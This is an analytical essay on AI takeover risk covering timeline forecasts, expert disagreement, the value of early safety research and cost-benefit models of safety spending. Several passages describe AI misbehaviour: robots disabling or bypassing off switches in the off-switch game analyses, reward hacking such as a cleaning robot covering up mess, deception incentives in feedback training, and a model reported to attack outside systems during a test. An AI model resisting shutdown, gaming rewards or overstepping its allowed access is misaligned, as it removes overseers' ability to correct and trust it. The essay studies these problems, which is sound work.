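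On 10 November 2026, the third panel of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, twelve experts chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, published its account of where AI was heading. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's conclusions, including that few people had predicted the current state of AI even five years earlier, and that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" were now emerging. Ten years earlier, the study's first panel had found no imminent threat. But the 2026 panel thought that the main source of progress, training with ever more data and computing power, was reaching its limits. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), it expected smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning to drive the next phase.

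The other group was the AI Futures Project, which had produced *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It defined this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

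Their reasoning relies heavily on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, each improvement can make the next one come sooner. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 times, and a figure near that would make 2027 much less likely.

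The forecast had also changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they inferred in November. To their credit, they were open about being wrong, but a forecast that one report can change so much may change again. Readers should also know that they want an industry-wide pause, though that doesn't make their estimate wrong.

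### Three dates that people confuse

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2047 comes from forecasters predicting different events. The surveys cover machines that can do every task, including plumbing and nursing. Lifland and colleagues forecast machines that can do research and office work, which could arrive years earlier.

Physical work needs a separate estimate. In the 2023 survey, the tasks researchers expected to take longest included solving a Millennium Prize problem and installing wiring in a house. A model from OpenAI has since produced a solution to a Millennium problem, but wiring a house still requires an electrician. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes robots as struggling in unstructured environments, with the notable exception of self-driving cars, which are now in mass use.

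Lin's claim depends on when a system could take over, which none of the large surveys covers. If human helpers did the physical work, a takeover could happen before there are capable robots. It might even happen before human-level AI as the surveys define it, because a system could seize a power grid without being better than people at tasks like folding laundry. For this reason, a commenter on the announcement of the 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts argued that dates for human-level AI reveal little about when AI could kill everyone. That goes a bit too far, since general ability would surely help, but forecasts of human-level AI can't be used as forecasts of a takeover.

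The surveys give some indirect evidence about the interval between them. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than people at every profession would exist within two years of human-level AI, and a 60% chance that it would exist within thirty years. Grace and colleagues also asked whether some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median respondent considered only one of them, "take actions to attain power", less likely than not.

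A system able to take over might never try, so an estimate of when one will exist has to be combined with a probability of harm. The researchers' median probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. A separate 2022 study led by Ezra Karger asked only about extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median AI expert said 3%. Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress the most, so their figure deserves less trust than their general record would suggest. But underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't prove them wrong about extinction, which nobody has a record of predicting.

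### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can turn off if it misbehaves. The other sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must have agreed with both statements, so they thought some catastrophic risks deserved concern even though AGI was far away.

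Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about safety research. On a scale where 4 is "know it well", most respondents scored 0 or 1 for instrumental convergence, the researchers' name for the argument from instrumental goals. He suggests that clearer explanation would help. It might, but the low concern could instead be the cause, because people who think a danger is remote have little reason to read about it. Only about 10% of those he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

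*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found similar disagreements by a different method, using language models to extract the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts or what would be bad. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree on the state of the technology but differ over how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, but the finding is encouraging because evidence can in principle settle such questions.

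### The case for long timelines

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the most developed case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate three stages that move at different speeds: inventing a method, building products that use it, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Adoption is usually slowest where mistakes do serious harm, because hospitals, courts and regulators want proof that a system is safe. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around it, which took decades. On this view, even very capable AI would take decades to transform society, because institutions limit how fast people adopt it.

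The evidence for this is good. Radiologists, whom Hinton expected AI to replace, still have jobs, partly because reading images is only one of the things they do. Constantin reports that the 2026 Stanford panel found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data and concluded that AI was "not yet paying its way". Forecasters who predicted little economic change were right even when they badly underestimated what the models could do.

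Slow adoption protects most against takeover if people would have to hand over power across the whole economy, because they would have many years of decisions in which to stop. It offers less protection in fields that adopt AI quickly. AI companies can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish it. Armed forces, which gave Skynet its missiles in the Terminator films, have not been slow either. According to Smith's summary, the Stanford panel found that military AI had gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts". Slow adoption also offers little protection against a system that breaks into a network, because the network's owner doesn't have to adopt it first.

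### What past errors allow us to infer

Recent progress in software and mathematics came sooner than forecasters expected, while their forecasts about the economy were roughly right. Prominent optimists expected AI to replace workers sooner than it has. This record supports earlier dates for AI that can do intellectual work, but gives much less reason to move the date for robots. It contains no settled forecasts about takeover.

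Errors in both directions are also a reason to widen the spread, which can matter more than moving the median. Suppose that the median wait for a system able to take over is 20 years, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chance that the system arrives within t years is

P(t) = Φ(ln(t / 20) / σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If σ is 0.6, the chance within five years is about 1%. If σ is 1.2, it is about 12%, although the median hasn't moved. The chance of waiting more than 80 years rises by the same amount, so less confidence makes both very early and very late dates more likely.

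In 2010, "distant" was a defensible summary of the median forecast. In December 2026, a sceptic who wants to set takeover aside as distant would have to show that the chance of it in the next few years is very small, and the record of forecasts doesn't justify that much confidence.

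## Decide whether research done early can help

Lin's case for setting takeover aside also holds only if the research can wait. That depends on how long a defence takes to develop, and on whether researchers can do useful work before they know what the dangerous machines will be like.

### Reasons to wait

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), gives a strong argument for delay, though he doesn't think it is always decisive. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may find that AI wasn't the biggest danger, that she had picked an unimportant part of the problem, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. People who start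 later may also have tools that make the same work easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

The 2008 report for the US Navy shows how this can happen. Anyone who spent the next decade perfecting the report's barrier around a robot's goals would have been preparing for a kind of machine that the leading AI companies don't build. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so nobody could have studied its faults in 2010.

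### Reasons to start

Ord also gives reasons for working early, including what he calls course setting. A group heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it finds out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an extreme example. According to a strategy update by MIRI (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would mean greater morality. Yudkowsky looked into this assumption, decided that he was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to making AI safe. If he had put off the question for twenty years, the institute might have spent that time working against what he now wants.

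Early work can also increase the amount of work done later. Ord thought one hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of labour later, though he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gave the example of AI governance. When Allan Dafoe told him ten years earlier that he was trying to found a field with that name, Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. A field is also easier to steer while it is small, because a few people choose the problems that their students will inherit.

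Research may have to be done in sequence, with each result depending on the one before. If so, extra money in the final year won't make up for a late start, just as extra builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was less certain of this than of anything else in the essay, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded in 2014 that the next decade should go mainly to recruitment, training and choosing a direction, with most of the specific research left until later. He made an exception for early technical work that would show whether the risk was credible or win it academic respect. This partly supports Lin, because Ord advised against a large early programme of specific defences. But he was not recommending inaction, since he thought that work on growing the field or choosing its direction could be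 worth ten times as much if done early.

His advice also depended on how far away the risk was. In 2014 he expected most of the risk from AI to be at least 25 to 35 years away. By 2026 his median estimate for when AI would be doubling the rate of scientific progress and able to take over if misaligned was 2038. With twelve years left instead of thirty, there is much less reason to save direct research for later.

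### Russell's reply to the Mars comparison

The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Andrew Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argued that the right time to worry depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long the work would take. He compared AI researchers instead to people planning to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what it would breathe, drink or eat.

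The asteroid example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a risk can be ignored because it is decades away. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni came close to this view when he described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objected that a catastrophe can't be ignored just because it is further off than that. But the comparison leaves out the problem of nearsightedness. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path, and the physics needed to deflect it won't have changed by 2069, whereas researchers in 2010 had no such knowledge of future AI.

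Russell's version of the Mars comparison is more useful because the settlers choose what to build. AI developers also choose what kind of system to build, whereas people don't affect an asteroid's path until they try to deflect it. Early research can therefore help developers choose a safer design as well as prepare a defence.

Russell also warns against trusting experts who say a technology is far off. In Scientific American, he recalls that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard invented the neutron-induced chain reaction the next day. One famous mistake doesn't show how often such experts are wrong, and it still took nine years to get from Szilard's idea to a working reactor.

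### How lead time changes the answer

Suppose, purely for illustration, that research on controlling advanced AI has a lead time of 15 years, meaning it takes that long to produce results people can use. Suppose also that a system able to take over has a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, a 30% chance of arriving between years 10 and 25, spread evenly over that period, and a 60% chance of arriving later or never.

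Research that starts now is ready in year 15, too late for the first 10% and for another 10% between years 10 and 15. Research that starts in ten years is ready in year 25, too late for all 40%. Starting now therefore covers 20 percentage points more, all between years 15 and 25.

If the research takes only 3 years and the first 10% is spread evenly over its ten years, starting now misses 3% and starting in ten years misses 16%.

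| Lead time | Missed if work starts now | Missed if work starts in ten years | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 3 years | 3% | 16% | 13 points |

If F(t) is the chance that the system arrives within t years and the research takes L years, then starting the research d years later adds F(L + d) − F(L) to the chance that the system arrives before the research is finished.

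A shorter lead time makes waiting for a warning more practical, though it doesn't remove the reason to start. If the lead time is 3 years, researchers can respond to any sign that appears three years ahead, but a lead time of 15 years would require a sign 15 years ahead, which the record of forecasts gives little reason to expect. Ord thinks the uncertainty probably won't clear up until the events are under way, when only crude responses are left. He also warns officials against believing whichever plausible date suits them, comparing this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

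The table counts any research finished in time as useful, so it leaves out nearsightedness. Suppose the 60% is split equally between "later" and "never". Research that starts in ten years is then ready in time in 30% of cases, and research that starts now is ready in 50%. If only one is possible, starting now is better only if early research is more than 60% as useful as later research (30 / 50 = 0.6). If it is a tenth as useful, as Ord suggested, waiting is better by 30 to 5.

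But society can fund some early research, accept that much of it will turn out to be misdirected, and still fund better-aimed research later. In this example, only the early work can help if the system arrives between years 15 and 25. If the early work is a tenth as useful, its benefit is equivalent to 2 points instead of 20, and whether it is worth funding depends on its cost.

People can also make the opposite mistake and give up on slow projects because AI might arrive first. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about existential risk. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that there is a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time. The book would therefore keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

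### A model of early and late arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, reached a conclusion more favourable to early research. At the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he compared safety work that would help if human-level AI came "soon", within 20 years, with work that would help if it came "later", between 20 and 70 years ahead. His formula for the value of a little extra work on each is

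v(S) / v(L) = p(S) / p(L) × n(S) / n(L) × r(L) / r(S),

where S is the soon problem and L is the later one. In words, he multiplies how likely soon is compared with later, how relevant today's work would be to each problem, and how much more work the later problem will receive in total.

For the last factor, Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how difficult a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Doubling 10 years of work takes 10 more years and doubling 100 takes 100 more, so an extra year adds ten times as much to the chance of success on a problem that will get 10 years of work as on one that will get 100. If AI comes soon, people will have had less time to work on its safety, so each person's contribution matters more.

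Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. The medians were 0.22 for likelihood, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, and their product is 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, although the median researcher thought the soon problem was less than a quarter as likely.

His second model assumes that work done now attracts more work later. It replaces the last two factors with the amount of past work on the later problem divided by the amount on the soon problem. The median estimate of this ratio was 3. Multiplying it by 0.22 gives 0.66, so under this model extra work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable as extra work on the soon problem. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models.

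The inputs are too uncertain to rely on either result. The first model gives about 0.1 with the lowest estimate for every factor and about 150 with the highest. No one researcher may have given all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. The model is still a good objection to inferring "not worth working on yet" directly from "unlikely to come soon". Few people will have prepared for an early arrival, partly because, as he points out, someone who spends twenty years on a 1% chance will most likely look foolish afterwards.

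### The off-switch game

If these arguments are right, much early research will be wasted and some will be very valuable. There is now enough of a record to check this.

Some early theory was about shutdown. The parcel-planning system described earlier resists being switched off when it expects to deliver more parcels by staying on. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

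Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot doesn't know which, but the person does.

- If the robot acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers, the person allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −20. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

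Deferring to the person is best because their decision gives the robot information it lacks. In general, the gain over the robot's next best option is the smaller of the action's expected benefit and its expected harm. Here the benefit is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the harm is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the gain is 6.

A robot that is certain of its aims gains nothing by deferring, because one of those amounts is zero. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, it expects +10 from acting and at most +10 from asking. If there is even a 1% chance that the person refuses by mistake, asking is worth only +9.9, so the robot does better by disabling the switch. But the robot may be wrong despite its certainty, and if the action is really worth −20, it has removed the person's only means of stopping it.

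A robot that is nearly certain its action is good may also bypass a person who makes mistakes. Suppose the chance of +10 is 95% instead of 60%. Acting is then worth 8.5, and deferring to somebody who never errs is worth 9.5. If the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, deferring is worth 8.45, slightly less than acting. Sometimes this is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult in the car, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a robot that merely underestimates a competent adult would also calculate that it should act without deferring.

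Designers can't solve this by making the robot unsure of everything, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but, beyond a certain point, reduced the value it produced, and that the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. They also note a limitation of their model, which is that the robot can learn only from the person's decision. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

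### What critics say about the game

Later researchers have found more exceptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to a wider range of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when people are only partly rational, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. It advises against building AI on machine-learning models that don't represent uncertainty.

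An AI may avoid being switched off even when the person overseeing it is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which the AI and the person know different things. In one, an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs are as follows.

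| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version running | +3 | −5 (computer crashes) |
| New version running | −1 (code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, for an average of +1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is +1.75. So under the best policy for both, the assistant bypasses the person half the time, even though they want the same thing and neither makes a mistake. The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the person everything it knows. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication, or giving the person more information, can make an AI defer less. This matters because people worry most about shutdown with systems that know far more than they do.

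In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questions the theorem's assumptions about the robot. The theorem requires a robot that maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability, and reads the person's preferences without error. Exact updating generally takes too much computation even for powerful computers, and Neth says that nothing in the transformer obviously corresponds to such decision rules. He also shows that the robot's incentive to ask first can be small. In one version of an example from Russell, a robot is 90% sure its user wants an expensive hotel. Its expected utility is 40 if it books the hotel outright and 40.5 if it asks first, so even a slight drawback to asking could remove the incentive.

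The theory has had little practical use so far. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that researchers had explored assistance games, the broader framework that includes the off-switch game, only in simple settings. It presents the first method that scales, an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible goals they have. The assistant significantly reduced the number of actions people needed. This is real progress, but it came nine years after the off-switch game and is still far from controlling an AI agent with access to a company's network.

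Safe interruptibility, which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2016, has a similar limitation. They showed that repeated interruptions need not distort what a system learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds only for particular learning algorithms, and only in the limit of long training.

### The cleaning robot

Other researchers deliberately avoided takeover scenarios. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote that extreme scenarios could make discussion of accidents needlessly speculative. They chose five problems that people could experiment on with existing methods and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

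A cleaning robot might knock over a vase that is in the way of its quickest route, which is a negative side effect. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its cameras or cover the mess up. If its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it might pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues call both of these reward hacking. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it has to learn this from limited oversight because its owners can't check every decision. It should try out ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It may also be dangerous in a factory if it keeps habits that were safe in an office.

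The list has lasted better than the proposed solutions. One proposal was to penalise a robot for changing its surroundings, but a simple penalty would lead the robot to prevent changes made by other people. Comparing the robot's effects with what would happen if it did nothing fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box when it stops. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the side-effects problem into a small puzzle in which the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal and can push a box along the way. Such puzzles are useful for comparing methods, but there is little sign that developers of large language models now rely on penalties for side effects.

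The problem was real. Amodei and colleagues warned that an objective covering one part of the world may implicitly express indifference to everything else. Ten years later, Claude Mythos 5 attacked outside systems to finish a test exercise. It also misjudged an unfamiliar setting, which is the problem of the office robot in the factory. The early researchers had correctly described a type of failure that Anthropic, the company Dario Amodei now runs, had still not prevented in 2026. This suggests that the research needed more than ten years, or more people, at least as strongly as it suggests that early research achieves little.

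### Learning from human preferences

The clearest practical success came in 2017 with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily specify, such as a backflip. One of their motives was the concern that an AI system's objective might not match human values.

In their method, a simulated robot moves about, and a person watches two clips of one or two seconds each and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign higher scores to the kind of clip people choose. If its total scores for the two clips are a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

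e^a / (e^a + e^b).

If two clips have equal predicted scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being the one a person prefers. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%. The robot then learns to earn high predicted scores, while people keep comparing new clips so that it can't exploit old errors in the predictor. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it a backflip.

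Developers later applied the method to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. They call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it became a standard part of turning a text predictor into an assistant. Christiano and colleagues had tested it only on video games and simulated robots, so it remained useful through a large change in technology, probably because it needs only a person who can compare two results and depends little on the kind of machine. Christiano and colleagues also describe it as a special case of the framework behind the off-switch game, one where the person can only state preferences. But the game's result about shutdown doesn't carry over to the method.

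Critics of the method say that a system trained on human approval can earn it by doing good work or by making bad work look good. *AssistanceZero* lists incentives for deception among the method's main drawbacks. Garber and colleagues cite research from 2024 showing that when people see only part of what a system does, this training can produce work with hidden flaws. Better-behaved assistants are also easier to sell, so the method may have helped speed up the development of the powerful systems that worried some of its inventors.

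Somebody might also have developed it without any concern about misalignment. Others had been training systems on human comparisons since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues mainly added scale. Companies would have wanted that anyway, though perhaps not by 2017.

### Work that its own funders gave up on

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on Agent Foundations, mathematical research on how an idealised agent would reason and make decisions. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a programme based more on engineering. Nate Soares, then one of its leaders, wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. It judged that the whole field, including itself, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most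 researchers were working on topics that avoided the central difficulties.

Agent Foundations also lost its institutional support. In a discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a commenter said that the leadership no longer had enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though the commenter was glad it existed. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee gave a more favourable personal opinion, calling the work a "slam dunk at the time" and saying that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did build on a 2015 paper on shutdown by Soares, Yudkowsky and others. That paper at best made a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, and the off-switch game improved on this by giving the robot a positive reason to defer. Influencing other theorists is a real benefit, but it doesn't amount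 to a working safeguard.

### Lead times in practice

Learning from human preferences took about five years to go from a paper in 2017 to widely used chatbots by the end of 2022. Research on shutdown has taken much longer. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would tend to protect themselves, the first formal treatment came in 2015, and in 2024 Garber and colleagues were still finding basic cases that the theory had missed. Each step relied on earlier ones, as Ord's argument about sequence would predict. But very few people worked on the problem in those years, so a lack of researchers may have caused the delay.

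A large programme in 2010 would probably have wasted most of its money on the wrong kind of machine, but a small one could have started work on shutdown and human feedback several years sooner, because neither required knowing about transformers. Lin's objection to "much effort" was therefore reasonable at the time, if it left room for a small programme.

By 2026 the difficulty of foreseeing what advanced AI would be like had become a much weaker reason to wait. Researchers can give a working model an email account and a reason to resist replacement, change its training and run the test again. But the results may not apply to more capable systems built differently. Ord advises people planning for advanced AI to arrive later to be less enthusiastic about approaches tailored to today's world, which is a reason to spread the research over several approaches.

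## Weigh the stakes against the cost

Research that starts in time can still cost more than it is worth. The usual test compares its cost with its expected value, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. For research on takeover, this comes down to

benefit = V × p × r.

V is the value at stake, p is the probability of a takeover if nobody does the research, and r is the share of that probability the research removes. The research passes the test if its expected benefit, p × r × V, exceeds its cost, C. C includes salaries, computing, and the value of what the researchers would have achieved in other work.

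### A worked example

Suppose V covers only the people now living in the United States, and a takeover would kill all of them. At about $10 million each, their 340 million lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion. If the risk of takeover is 1% and research removes a hundredth of that risk, the benefit is $340 billion. This total sounds implausibly large because it adds up modest benefits to 340 million people. Each person's risk of death falls by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $1,000 at this rate, and a $10 billion programme costs each of them about $29.

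The programme breaks even when the risk equals C / (V × r). The table shows this break-even risk for a $10 billion programme, along with the benefit at two estimates described earlier: the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100, and 5%, the lower of the AI researchers' two medians.

| Share of the risk removed | Benefit if the risk is 0.38% | Benefit if the risk is 5% | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
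| A hundredth | $129 billion | $1.7 trillion | 0.03% |
| A ten-thousandth | $1.3 billion | $17 billion | 3% |
| A millionth | $13 million | $170 million | None |

The result depends mostly on r, the share of the risk that research removes, which is also the number people know least about. Moving from the bottom row to the top multiplies the benefit by 10,000, while moving from the superforecasters' estimate to the researchers' multiplies it by 13. If research removes only a millionth of the risk, the programme loses money even if a takeover is certain.

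The $10 million is a "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses that figure for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Using $14.2 million instead of $10 million raises V to $4.8 quadrillion and reduces the lowest break-even risk in the table from 0.03% to 0.02%, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about r.

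The example also assumes that a takeover kills everyone, unlike the one in *Colossus*. If only one takeover in ten killed everyone, the benefit in lives saved would be a tenth as large, though the total benefit would also include whatever people would pay to stay free. On the other hand, the example leaves out 96% of the world's population and everyone not yet born.

### Why future generations can be left out

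In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments need only this kind of calculation to decide how much to spend on prevention. Many advocates of work on existential risk are longtermists, people particularly concerned with humanity's distant future. They often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from living happy lives. Shulman and Thornley point out that many voters reject this premise. The argument would also justify extreme sacrifices from people alive now for minuscule reductions in risk. Standard cost-benefit analysis avoids both problems, and governments already use it.

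Their estimate of the danger starts from Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%,

or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population that should stay under 9 billion until 2035. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is then at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or about 1%. They say this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

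AI alone accounts for a little over half of that, about 0.6%. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and they accept that the worst danger from AI may come after this decade. But their argument only needs a figure above the break-even level. It is harder to show what the money would buy. For pandemics they can list protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories, but there is no equally concrete list for research on takeover.

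### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's annual output, to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so Jones asks what a similar response to AI would cost.

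In his model, one person stands for everybody. This person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. After a period of several years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β L,

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, L is the value of the life that follows and β discounts it for arriving later. Spending lowers the risk according to

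δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before.

For his baseline, Jones sets the initial risk at 1% and assumes that money can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The period lasts ten years, a life is worth $10 million, and future generations are given no weight. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The next table shows the results when he changes one assumption at a time.

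| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Period of 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

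Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs but zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, since he puts GDP per person at around $85,000. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 to someone whose life is worth $10 million. The discrepancy most likely arises because Jones adds up ten years of spending when he works out how much risk it removes, but appears to weigh the cost as if it were one year's consumption.

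His rule for when to spend nothing shows how much this matters. It says that the best level is zero if

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years and W is what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending pays. If the cost covers all ten years, T drops out, the product is 0.3, and the best level is zero.

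The corrected model can still justify large budgets. Without the approximation in that rule, spending becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4%, and at 5% the best level is about 8% of GDP a year. But the model no longer supports Jones's claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios with risks of 2% or less.

Jones's simpler estimate doesn't have this problem. Someone whose life is worth $10 million would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, or $5,000 a year for twenty years, which is roughly 6% of GDP per person. That is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk. Jones says the justified amount depends on how effective the spending is.

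### What research could remove

Nobody has measured that effectiveness, because there is no record of averted takeovers to estimate it from. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $10 billion would remove only about 1/8,000 of the total risk, close to the middle row of the first table. He chose that number as a plausible starting point and varied it widely.

Other economic models also have to assume how much spending reduces the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even at the low probability they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They conclude that underinvestment in safety research is "colossal". But their calculation assumes that the payments make a good outcome certain. A real programme would remove only part of the risk, so their result is a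 ceiling on what safety is worth.

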